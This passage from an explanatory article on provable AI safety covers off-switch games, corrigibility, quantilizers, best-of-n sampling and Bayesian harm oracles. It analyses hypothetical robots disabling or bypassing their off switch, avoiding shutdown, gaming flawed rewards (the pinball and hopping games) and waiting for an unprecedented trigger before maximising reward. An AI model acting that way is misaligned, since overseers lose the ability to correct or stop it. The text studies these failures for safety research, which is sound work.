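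The added assumption doesn't close the gap. An interpreter that runs any program it receives but always leaves the screen blank can run everything that a computer can, and it is obviously harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same idea in their own proof when they say that the isolated program can't hurt anybody. Their conclusion is correct for a machine that runs arbitrary programs and lets the results determine whether it harms people. No checker can sort all the possible inputs to such a machine into harmful and harmless ones. But designers can avoid building that machine, or can limit what its programs can do.

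The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made a similar reply in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure settles every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, engineers can predict a good deal about a particular program, especially if they wrote it to be predictable. CSER added that an AI need not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. This point is weaker now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code. The blank-screen interpreter suggests that designers can still restrict what that code may do without restricting what it may compute.

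Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to restricted programs. They said that formal verification works for tasks such as train scheduling, but not for a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change and takes the state of the world as its input. They have a point, but it has little to do with halting. A program can harm people through its advice about an epidemic even if it contains no single instruction that a verifier could forbid. Proving such a program safe would require a specification of harm and a world model, even if the halting problem were easy.

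Alfonseca and colleagues also say that in the best case a checker will have a small but positive error rate. Their theorem shows that a checker that always answers yes or no must be wrong about some program, but that program may never come up, so the theorem doesn't give an error rate. A checker that may answer "don't know" need not be wrong about any program. In their earlier preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), they noted that people use phones every day without a proof that no app will start a nuclear war. They doubted whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and said that computability theory could not settle the question.

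### Programs built for proof

A theorem about all programs doesn't rule out a proof that a particular program is safe, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find one. Proving the Goldbach program safe is as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture. Some safe programs can't be proved safe at all in a given theory. One example is a program that searches through all the proofs in a consistent theory that includes arithmetic, and opens the safe only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. The program is safe, and a stronger theory can prove this, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the original theory can't. Nobody would write such a program for a practical purpose, and a designer who wants a proof can choose a program whose safety has a more ordinary explanation.

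In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), a preprint later published in a journal, Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary model. But they point out that a designer can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations, each with a proof of alignment. They therefore recommend building alignment into the architecture instead of expecting to check for it afterwards in an arbitrary model. They also want the definition of acceptable behaviour to require that the AI always reaches a final state in a finite number of steps.

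Building a system from proven parts works only if the proven property still holds when the parts are combined. An operation that reads a secret memo and one that publishes a report can each be harmless alone but leak the memo together. The designer needs an invariant that covers such combinations, and proving it may be most of the work.

Requiring programs to halt removes the halting problem but doesn't by itself make safety decidable, as a counterexample from Pérez-Acle shows. For any program M, there is another that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This second program always halts, but it outputs 0 for every n exactly when M never stops, so anyone who could decide whether it always outputs 0 could solve the halting problem. Decidability also requires a limit on the inputs. Pérez-Acle reports that Melo and colleagues study architectures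 with fixed-length inputs, which can be evaluated exactly because someone could in principle try every input. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible inputs.

Finite memory has the same effect and the same drawback. Every real computer has limited memory, and a program that uses m bits of it, including its place in the code, has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs for 2ᵐ steps on a fixed input without doing anything forbidden, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so running it that long decides whether it is safe on that input. With 100 bits, or less than 13 bytes, this could take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which is around 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that must be right about every program of this size can't avoid such running times in the worst case,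 and that it also needs more than roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

It is possible to prove that a well-designed program is safe without checking its states one by one. The token argument for the railway signals takes a few lines, and it would be no longer if the program had a million times as many states. But a gate that accepts only programs of a recognizable form rejects many others that are safe. Pérez-Acle measured this for small finite models in which an exact answer was available. The simplest rule, which accepts a model only if it contains no forbidden operation, admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Engineers already accept this kind of limitation in Linux, where the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of the operating system, admits only programs that it can prove safe.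 Programmers have to rewrite any safe code that it rejects.

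## The off-switch game and Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

In the 2017 book chapter *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, UC Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compared devising provably enforceable restrictions for a superintelligent machine to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent. He would rather give the machine an incentive to accept correction.

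Russell's design follows three principles. The machine's only purpose is to realize human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. He calls a machine "provably beneficial" if a theorem shows that a person can expect to be better off with it than without it, whatever that person's values are. He claimed such theorems only for simple cases, under assumptions he called reasonable "if not strictly true". In a 2023 *Progress Report*, his Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) still said its objective was to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems".

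The machine's goal refers to human values, so its designers don't have to list them. They still have to specify how people's behaviour reflects their values, and most of the objections concern that step.

### Assistance games

The assistance game formalizes the three principles. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it under that longer name. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring people's goals from their behavior. A robot could learn in this way that its owner wants coffee in the morning, but it should then help the owner get coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

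In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises those probabilities as it watches her. The human "knows" θ only in the sense that she acts as if she did, and she may be unable to state it.

Because the human and the robot share a payoff, she has a reason to teach it what she values. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, but the robot starts out considering all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the human ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer θ is above one half, estimate it at 0.75, and make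 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that assumes people always act as they would alone can therefore misread someone who is teaching it.

### Why an uncertain robot defers

The same four researchers, Russell among them, applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A machine with almost any fixed goal has some reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

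The robot is considering one action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to her by announcing the action and letting her allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose she chooses correctly, allowing the action when U is positive and stopping it when U is negative. Deferring is then worth U in the first case and 0 in the second, or max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so whatever the robot believes about U,

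E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 ).

The left side is the expected value of deferring, and the right side is the larger of the expected values of acting and switching off. If the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative, deferring is strictly better because it avoids the possible losses from acting and keeps the possible gains that switching off would give up.

For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

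| Robot's choice | Payoff if the action is good | Payoff if the action is bad | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A robot that defers is provably beneficial in the sense that the human is never worse off with it than with no robot. She gets at least 0 from it, whatever the value of U.

Deferring is better than acting only if her choice depends on U. If a coin toss decided whether the robot went ahead, deferring would be worth 1, half the 2 the robot expects from acting. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, deferring and acting both yield 10, so any chance that she will press the switch by mistake makes acting better.

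### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

The value of deferring falls to 2, the same as acting, when the human's probability of error, e, is 0.4. In general, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, deferring yields 10(p − e) and acting yields 10(2p − 1). Deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong if it acts.

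Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They describe a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They model a human who errs less when more is at stake, allowing an action of value U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

With β = 5, she errs about 12 per cent of the time when U is 10 or −10, and 45 per cent of the time when it is 1 or −1. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

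Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is the rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours deferring if her choices follow U closely enough. Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, though, because a robot that discounts good evidence is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

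Russell agrees that people are irrational and inconsistent, and points out that the loser of a chess game didn't lose on purpose. He thinks robots can learn from such behaviour only with much better cognitive models of humans. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to solve assistance games that doesn't require a rational human, but the robot still needs a correct description of how the human chooses.

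The robot may also serve many people at once. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that impossibility theorems about voting then apply, and that people may have an incentive to mislead the robot about their preferences. The off-switch theorem also assumes that taking up the human's attention doesn't reduce utility. If asking her reduced utility by more than 4 in the example, even a robot with a perfect overseer would act without asking.

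### A robot that has learned enough

As the robot learns, p moves towards 1 and fewer people are reliable enough to be worth asking. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out MIRI's side of a dispute with CHAI. It argues that an AI unsure of its goal does best to learn the goal by observing people, and then no longer needs their corrections. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and whose only uncertainty about human preferences is which colour that is.

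Russell's second principle allows that the machine may never become completely certain. That is a weak reply, because a robot that is 99 per cent sure already has reason to ignore someone who errs 2 per cent of the time. A better reply seems to be that a robot with accurate beliefs should stop asking at that point, since acting yields 9.8 on average and deferring 9.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knew a person's values exactly might not know a fact about the world that the person knows, so the off switch would still be useful.

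These replies assume that the robot's beliefs are accurate, but people want an off switch largely in case those beliefs are wrong. The original paper also acknowledges that the robot in the game can get information only from whether the human presses the switch. If the robot could disable the switch, learn U without penalty and then decide, its expected payoff would be 6, compared with 6 − 10e from deferring, so any human error would make disabling the switch the better choice. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists this limit on the robot's information among the conditions on which the result depends.

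### A wrong prior

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out what can happen when the robot's beliefs are wrong. In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for both values of θ, so although the faulty robot is properly uncertain about θ, nothing the human does can persuade it to choose the safe action.

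The error and θ = 1 coincide 5 per cent of the time, and the human then loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to her expected payoff. She gains at most 2 in the other cases, so she is better off without the robot. Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore changes nothing. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because it requires the robot to have correct beliefs.

If the programmers instead force the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives her 0.9 on average. The loss returns if the robot can avoid the states in which the order works. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes a working robot shut down too. Under a method called utility indifference, the reward exactly matches what the robot would expect from continuing, so a trivial advantage can decide whether it shuts down. In one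 of Carey's cases, the robot avoids the switch because doing so earns it a tiny reward.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had already proposed a way to check whether a robot's model is wrong. The robot obeys for a set number of steps, and if its model has predicted the human's orders poorly, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell two actions apart. The human always orders the better one, the robot predicts her orders perfectly, and after the trial period it always carries out the worse one. Carey recommends a shutdown module small enough to verify, which would work even if the rest of the system contained large errors. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove the module, which Carey's paper leaves as an open problem.

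### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A robot with correct beliefs and a perfectly rational overseer may still bypass the switch if it has private information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, show this with an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

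| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 with version 2.0, so she agrees, for an expected payoff of 1. The assistant does best by running legacy code without asking, which yields 1 on average, and asking only about modern code. When asked, she then knows that the code is modern and allows it only on version 2.0, which yields 2.5 on average. The overall payoff is 1.75, and the assistant bypasses her half the time.

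Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human's observations already reveal about the situation. Between that case and the opposite one, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less. If the assistant could tell the human the code type, it could always ask, and the payoff would rise to 2. But in games where the assistant can't report everything it sees, adding one message to its vocabulary can take it from always deferring to almost never deferring. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds costs for asking and overseeing. In its off-switch example, asking every time can lead the human to stop good proposals, because the request no longer carries any information.

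The assistants in these games bypass the switch for the human's benefit, so she loses nothing if the model is right. But she can't tell from the bypass alone whether her assistant is one of these or one of Carey's faulty robots.

### Rewarding deference directly

Designers can also make an AI defer by rewarding it for deferring, whatever it believes about human values. Researchers call willingness to be corrected or shut down "corrigibility". Under the standard definition, which Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong gave in 2015, a corrigible AI shuts down when told to, neither prevents anyone from pressing its shutdown button nor causes them to press it, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Orseau and Armstrong proved in 2016 that some learning algorithms can be interrupted repeatedly without distorting what they eventually learn, but the result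 holds only in the limit.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the AI five scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The first score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or shutting down unasked. The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. Nayebi proves that in a single round every optimal AI waits, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth, whatever the human and the AI each know and even if the human makes mistakes.

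The proof is fairly short because most of the conclusion follows directly from how the scores are defined. Nayebi's assistant would always ask about the file-deleting code, so if it couldn't send messages, the human would get 1 instead of 1.75. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant isn't necessarily beneficial, since it can wait for approval and then do something harmful that the human approved. Nayebi uses a theorem by Carey and Everitt to show that people aren't worse off on average. The theorem requires that the human press the switch whenever she expects harm and that shutting down at the start do no harm on average.

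The theorem for many rounds has a more restrictive premise. It requires a safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the AI gives to the next round's reward relative to this round's, and S includes the weights of the first four scores. The margin is at most α₄, the weight of the fourth score. Each of the first four weights is at least α₄, so S is more than 4α₄, and the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1. γ must therefore be below one ninth, so a reward two rounds away counts for less than one eighty-first as much as a reward now. An AI that plans long tasks needs a γ close to 1. The limit of one ninth holds for any weights, so widening the gaps between them as γ rises, as Nayebi suggests, does not remove it. The bound on the probability of failure also contains a factor that grows at least ninefold with each round and exceeds 380 million after ten, so the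 bound is informative only if the errors are extremely small.

### From the game to a trained system

Nayebi proposes approximating the five scores in today's language models, for example by using tests of factual accuracy to estimate truthfulness, and regards the remaining problem as ordinary machine learning. But the theorem assumes that the learned scores are close to the true ones on every possible history, and no finite set of tests can establish that.

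The off-switch theorem is likewise a guarantee about an idealized game. The player in that game assigns probabilities to what a human values and chooses whatever has the highest expected value under them. Training a neural network on human feedback produces a program that scores well in training, but nobody has proved that such a program holds these probabilities or acts on them. So even if every premise about the human is true, the guarantee still lacks one of the conditions that Kang and Kim list, a match between the model and the deployed system.

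Developers could try to build the ideal player as a program that calculates these expectations. Malik and colleagues exponentially reduced the computation required, which let them solve larger problems than before, but the calculation remains difficult. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what the robot should infer from the human's action depends on her whole strategy, including what she would have done with different values.

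## Quantilizers, which limit harm relative to a trusted source of actions

A robot in an assistance game needs a correct account of how people's choices reflect their values. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which needs only a source of fairly safe actions, such as what a person would do in the same situation. She presented it at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the work.

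A maximizer takes whichever action has the highest estimated utility, which is dangerous if its utility function leaves something out. In Taylor's example, an AI that tries to win money on the stock market has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer uses the same estimates less aggressively. Let γ be the base distribution, so that γ(a) is the probability that the trusted source would take action a. The quantilizer does the following:

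1. Rank the actions by estimated utility.
2. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together have probability q under γ.
3. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to γ.

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer acts as a person would in the best 1% of attempts, according to the estimates. With q = 1 it copies the source, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the source might take.

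### The bound and its proof

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. An action in the top fraction has probability γ(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action on the boundary may get less, and all lower-ranked actions get 0. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number from 0 upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

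E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c] / q.

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the source. The proof assumes only that the harm c is never negative, so nobody has to define harm. This avoids Goertzel's worry that human values are too fuzzy to put into a precise goal G.

Of all the rules with this guarantee, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility. Suppose a rule P keeps expected harm within 1/q times the source's for every possible harm function c. Since c could be 1 for any single action a and 0 for all others, P(a) can't exceed γ(a)/q. The quantilizer maximizes expected utility under these limits because it gives the top-ranked action its maximum probability, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

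Taylor reached the same rule from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it for control. In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), she assumed that the estimated utility U exceeds the true utility by at most k on average under γ. A quantilizer's expected true utility is then at least E_Q[U] − k/q, and for some q no other rule guarantees more. If k is 0.1, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the possible loss from 0.2 to 1, so the guarantee improves only if E_Q[U] rises by more than 0.8.

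All this assumes the worst about where the errors are. The errors of real scoring models may not be the worst possible, and a method that takes advantage of this can do better, so *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a pessimism term to a related selection method.

### One action and a hundred

Suppose the source causes a disaster once in 10,000 actions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has at most a 1 per cent chance of causing one per action. Over 100 actions these bounds add up to 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing, although the source would have only about a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster over the same number of actions. With q = 0.1 the bounds add up to 10 per cent, provided that the source stays equally safe in the situations the quantilizer's earlier actions lead to.

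The quantilizer could instead choose a complete plan of 100 actions in one draw. The source's plans end in disaster about 1 per cent of the time, so q = 0.1 again gives a bound of about 0.1. Choosing whole plans therefore hardly changes the bound if single actions cause the disasters, but it matters much more if the harm comes from a combination of actions. With q = 0.1, choosing step by step can make a particular sequence of 100 actions up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the source, while choosing the whole plan at once can make it at most 10 times as likely.

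Steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, a trading AI might buy or sell one share each minute, with the base distribution giving each choice a probability of one half. A computer elsewhere records every purchase as 0 and every sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. A quantilizer that chooses each trade separately with q = 0.5 at most doubles the probability of any one trade, but it can write any program this way. The base distribution would produce the same program with probability 2 to the power of −1,000,000. Choosing all million trades in one draw would at most double that probability.

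The protection reduces performance somewhat. Suppose the task is to name two numbers between 0 and 1, the score is their sum, and the source picks both uniformly at random.

| Rule | Average score | Largest factor by which any pair becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the source | 1 | 1 |
| Choose a pair from the top 12.5% of pairs | 1.67 | 8 |
| Choose each number from its top 12.5% | 1.88 | 64 |

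The gap becomes enormous for long tasks. A designer who wants the stronger guarantee also has to rank complete plans before the AI begins. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### What the source has to be like

The theorem is useful only if the base distribution is safe on average, the AI can sample from it, and it contains useful actions. The first and last conditions can conflict. If the base distribution produces a useful plan with probability s, the quantilizer finds one with probability at most s/q, so success is likely only if q is about as small as s. If the base distribution causes disasters with probability d, the bound on the quantilizer's probability of disaster is then about d/s. This bound is small only if the base distribution is much more likely to produce a useful plan than to cause a disaster.

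That seems realistic for writing a good computer program. It seems much less realistic for a cure that a scientist would propose once in a billion attempts, because the chance of disaster would have to be far below one in a billion. Sampling would also take about a billion draws for each choice. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind judged that making agents optimize less strongly would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure, because it restricts all their planning equally.

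Harmful actions may also be concentrated among the high scorers. If every disaster in the base distribution ranks in the top fraction q, the quantilizer's risk equals the bound. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible outputs. Two are ordinary, each with probability 0.49 and with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a rare "hack" with probability 0.02 and an acceptability of 0.4, but a flawed score ranks it first, followed by the better ordinary output. A quantilizer that used this score would do as follows:

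| q | Chance of the hack | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Some selection helps here, but too much is harmful. A designer can't determine the best q from the theorem without knowing where the hacks are.

A subtler problem is that a source can be safe on average only because its large harms and large benefits cancel. Suppose the remote effects of everyday actions are worth +1,000 half the time and −1,000 the other half, averaging zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might happen to draw only from the harmful half, which averages −1,000. The theorem still holds because it leaves out benefits. The source's expected harm is then 500, and the theorem allows the quantilizer twice that.

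Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. In the paper's model, the true value of an action is its explicit reward plus a hidden part. If the hidden part has an upper limit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either copying the source or maximizing the explicit reward gives a better guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying the source gives any guarantee.

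MIRI hoped that a good base distribution would also prevent some familiar failures. A quantilizer would be unlikely to lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease, or to hand its task to a maximizer, if such actions are very rare in its base distribution. The second example is less reassuring now that people routinely give tasks to AI agents, because a faithful copy of their behaviour would do so too. A poor base distribution can remove all the benefit. The power-seeking theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) cover quantilizers whose base distribution weights all available options equally.

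### Three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. The first rewarded a car for being far to the right, so an ordinary learning agent parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. The second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and it leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human games.

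The quantilizers did better than the agents trained to maximize reward in all three games. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping than a network that copied all the human games, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network with the car and at pinball. Pinball was the only game in which the theorem gave a guarantee. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, and there were 380 recorded pinball games, so the top tenth contained 38. The results support quantilizing over maximizing a bad reward, but they give only weak evidence that quantilizing improves on imitation.

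### Best-of-n sampling

The LessWrong page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. Language models have made it easier to approximate, because a model trained to predict human writing is a source that developers can sample. They can draw N outputs, score them, and return one of the best m at random. Each draw is output y with probability γ(y), and a draw that ranks among the best m is returned with probability 1/m. Summed over N draws, the probability of returning y is therefore at most (N/m) × γ(y). Picking at random from the best 100 of 10,000 outputs satisfies the bound for q = 0.01 exactly, without calculating γ.

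Developers more often use best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. This is the case m = 1, so no output becomes more than n times as likely as under the base model, and best-of-100 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), best-of-n scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model with probability n/(n+1), which is 99.0 per cent for n = 100. For the quantilizer, which is the optimal rule, the probability is 99.5 per cent.

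An output can score highly without being good. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which the scoring model was trained on preference labels with 25 per cent noise, about the level of disagreement in real annotations. Results got worse once n, the number of outputs sampled, exceeded 16. *Privacy Without Regret* cites a theorem that the loss from scoring errors can grow roughly with the square root of n, even as the win rate approaches 1.

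Softer selection, which favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the top one, helps a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots. A verifier scored candidate actions for safety and progress, and as the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured those with over-optimistic scores. The experimenters then chose at random among 75 candidates, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. With the better settings, the robot completed tasks safely about 8 to 9 percentage points more often than the 43.8 per cent it achieved without steering. Most of that gain was lost when scores had little influence on the choice, and no setting was best on every measure.

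### Penalties for leaving a reference model

When developers train a language model to earn reward, they usually penalize it for departing from a reference model. The most common measure is the KL divergence, the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a bound on this divergence of log n − (n−1)/n for best-of-n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. Some researchers prefer the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in likelihood more heavily. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes one such method by Laidlaw and colleagues.

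A limit on either average is weaker than a cap on every output. Suppose again that the source causes a disaster once in 10,000 times, and set each limit at the value that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have:

| What is limited | Limit | Highest chance of disaster it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in each output's probability | 100 times | 1% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 10% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 | 57% |

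The KL limit allows so much because a model can use all of the permitted divergence on one rare kind of output. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closer to a quantilizer. It replaces each reward with its rank among the reference model's outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then applies a KL penalty with weight β. The ideal solution makes no output more than about 1/β times as likely as under the reference model. With β = 0.01, the cap is about 100, and only the top 5 per cent or so of outputs become more likely. Training may not reach the ideal solution, so the cap is not guaranteed to hold for the trained model.

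### When the source is itself a prediction

Developers rarely have the true distribution of human actions, so the bound applies to a model's prediction of it. If people would never take some action but the model gives it one chance in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it one time in 100. Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), suggested building quantilizers by asking a predictive model for outputs that meet a high standard, but doubted that this would add much safety. A model asked for work far beyond human ability might predict what a dangerous AI would write.

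Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved a related result for KL penalties. They considered an ideal statistical imitator, which keeps every computable hypothesis that fits its data and gives more weight to simpler ones. One such hypothesis is that people will behave as they always have until some event E, and will then do whatever maximizes the AI's reward. If E has never happened, the data cannot contradict this hypothesis. An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue nearly maximal reward. Over the agent's whole life, its KL divergence from the imitator is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe E and the maximizing behaviour, even if the people being imitated would never act that way.

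More data helps very little. It rules out some events as triggers, but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows over time more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also trained Mixtral, an openly available language model, to earn reward under a KL penalty. The original model gives simple behaviour some probability, and the trained model exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment did not confirm another part of their argument, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, so it need not give weight to actions the person might never take. In theory this avoids the problem, but the exact method needs too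 much computation to run, and they could not test it.

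## A Bayesian oracle that bounds the probability of harm

A quantilizer limits harm only relative to a source of actions that people already trust. A guardrail could instead estimate the harm of each action an AI proposes and block it if the estimate is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked when such an estimate is reliable, given that nobody knows the true probability of harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who received the 2018 Turing Award, also co-authored the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

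The oracle keeps a list of hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation and to each action causing harm. A hypothesis's prior is its probability before the oracle receives any data, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability the hypothesis assigned to the data. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After one toss lands heads, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.45), or about 0.36.

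Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory. Averaging their estimates of harm goes wrong if the correct member is in a small minority. Relying on the most alarmed member is safe but would rule out almost everything. The paper's bounds use the most alarming estimate among theories that are still plausible.

### Independent and dependent data

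In the simpler case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior above zero. Its posterior then converges to 1 with probability 1, provided no two hypotheses make identical predictions. Convergence can be slow. If a coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, it typically takes around 680 tosses to go from odds of 1,000 to 1 against the truth to 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

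To judge an action, the oracle multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the probability of harm under that hypothesis, and picks the hypothesis with the largest product. Once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, the harm probability under the chosen hypothesis is at least the true one, because the chosen hypothesis has a product at least as large as the true hypothesis's and a posterior no larger. The theorem guarantees that the true hypothesis will eventually have the highest posterior and keep it, but not by when, so users can't tell whether the bound holds yet.

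An AI that acts in the world doesn't collect independent data, because its own actions affect what it sees. The true hypothesis may then never take the lead. If the AI never opens a certain door, for example, it can't distinguish between hypotheses about what is behind it. But the truth is still unlikely to lose most of its weight. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

posterior of the truth ≥ δ × prior of the truth, at all times.

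With a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, there is a 99 per cent chance that the posterior never falls below 0.001.

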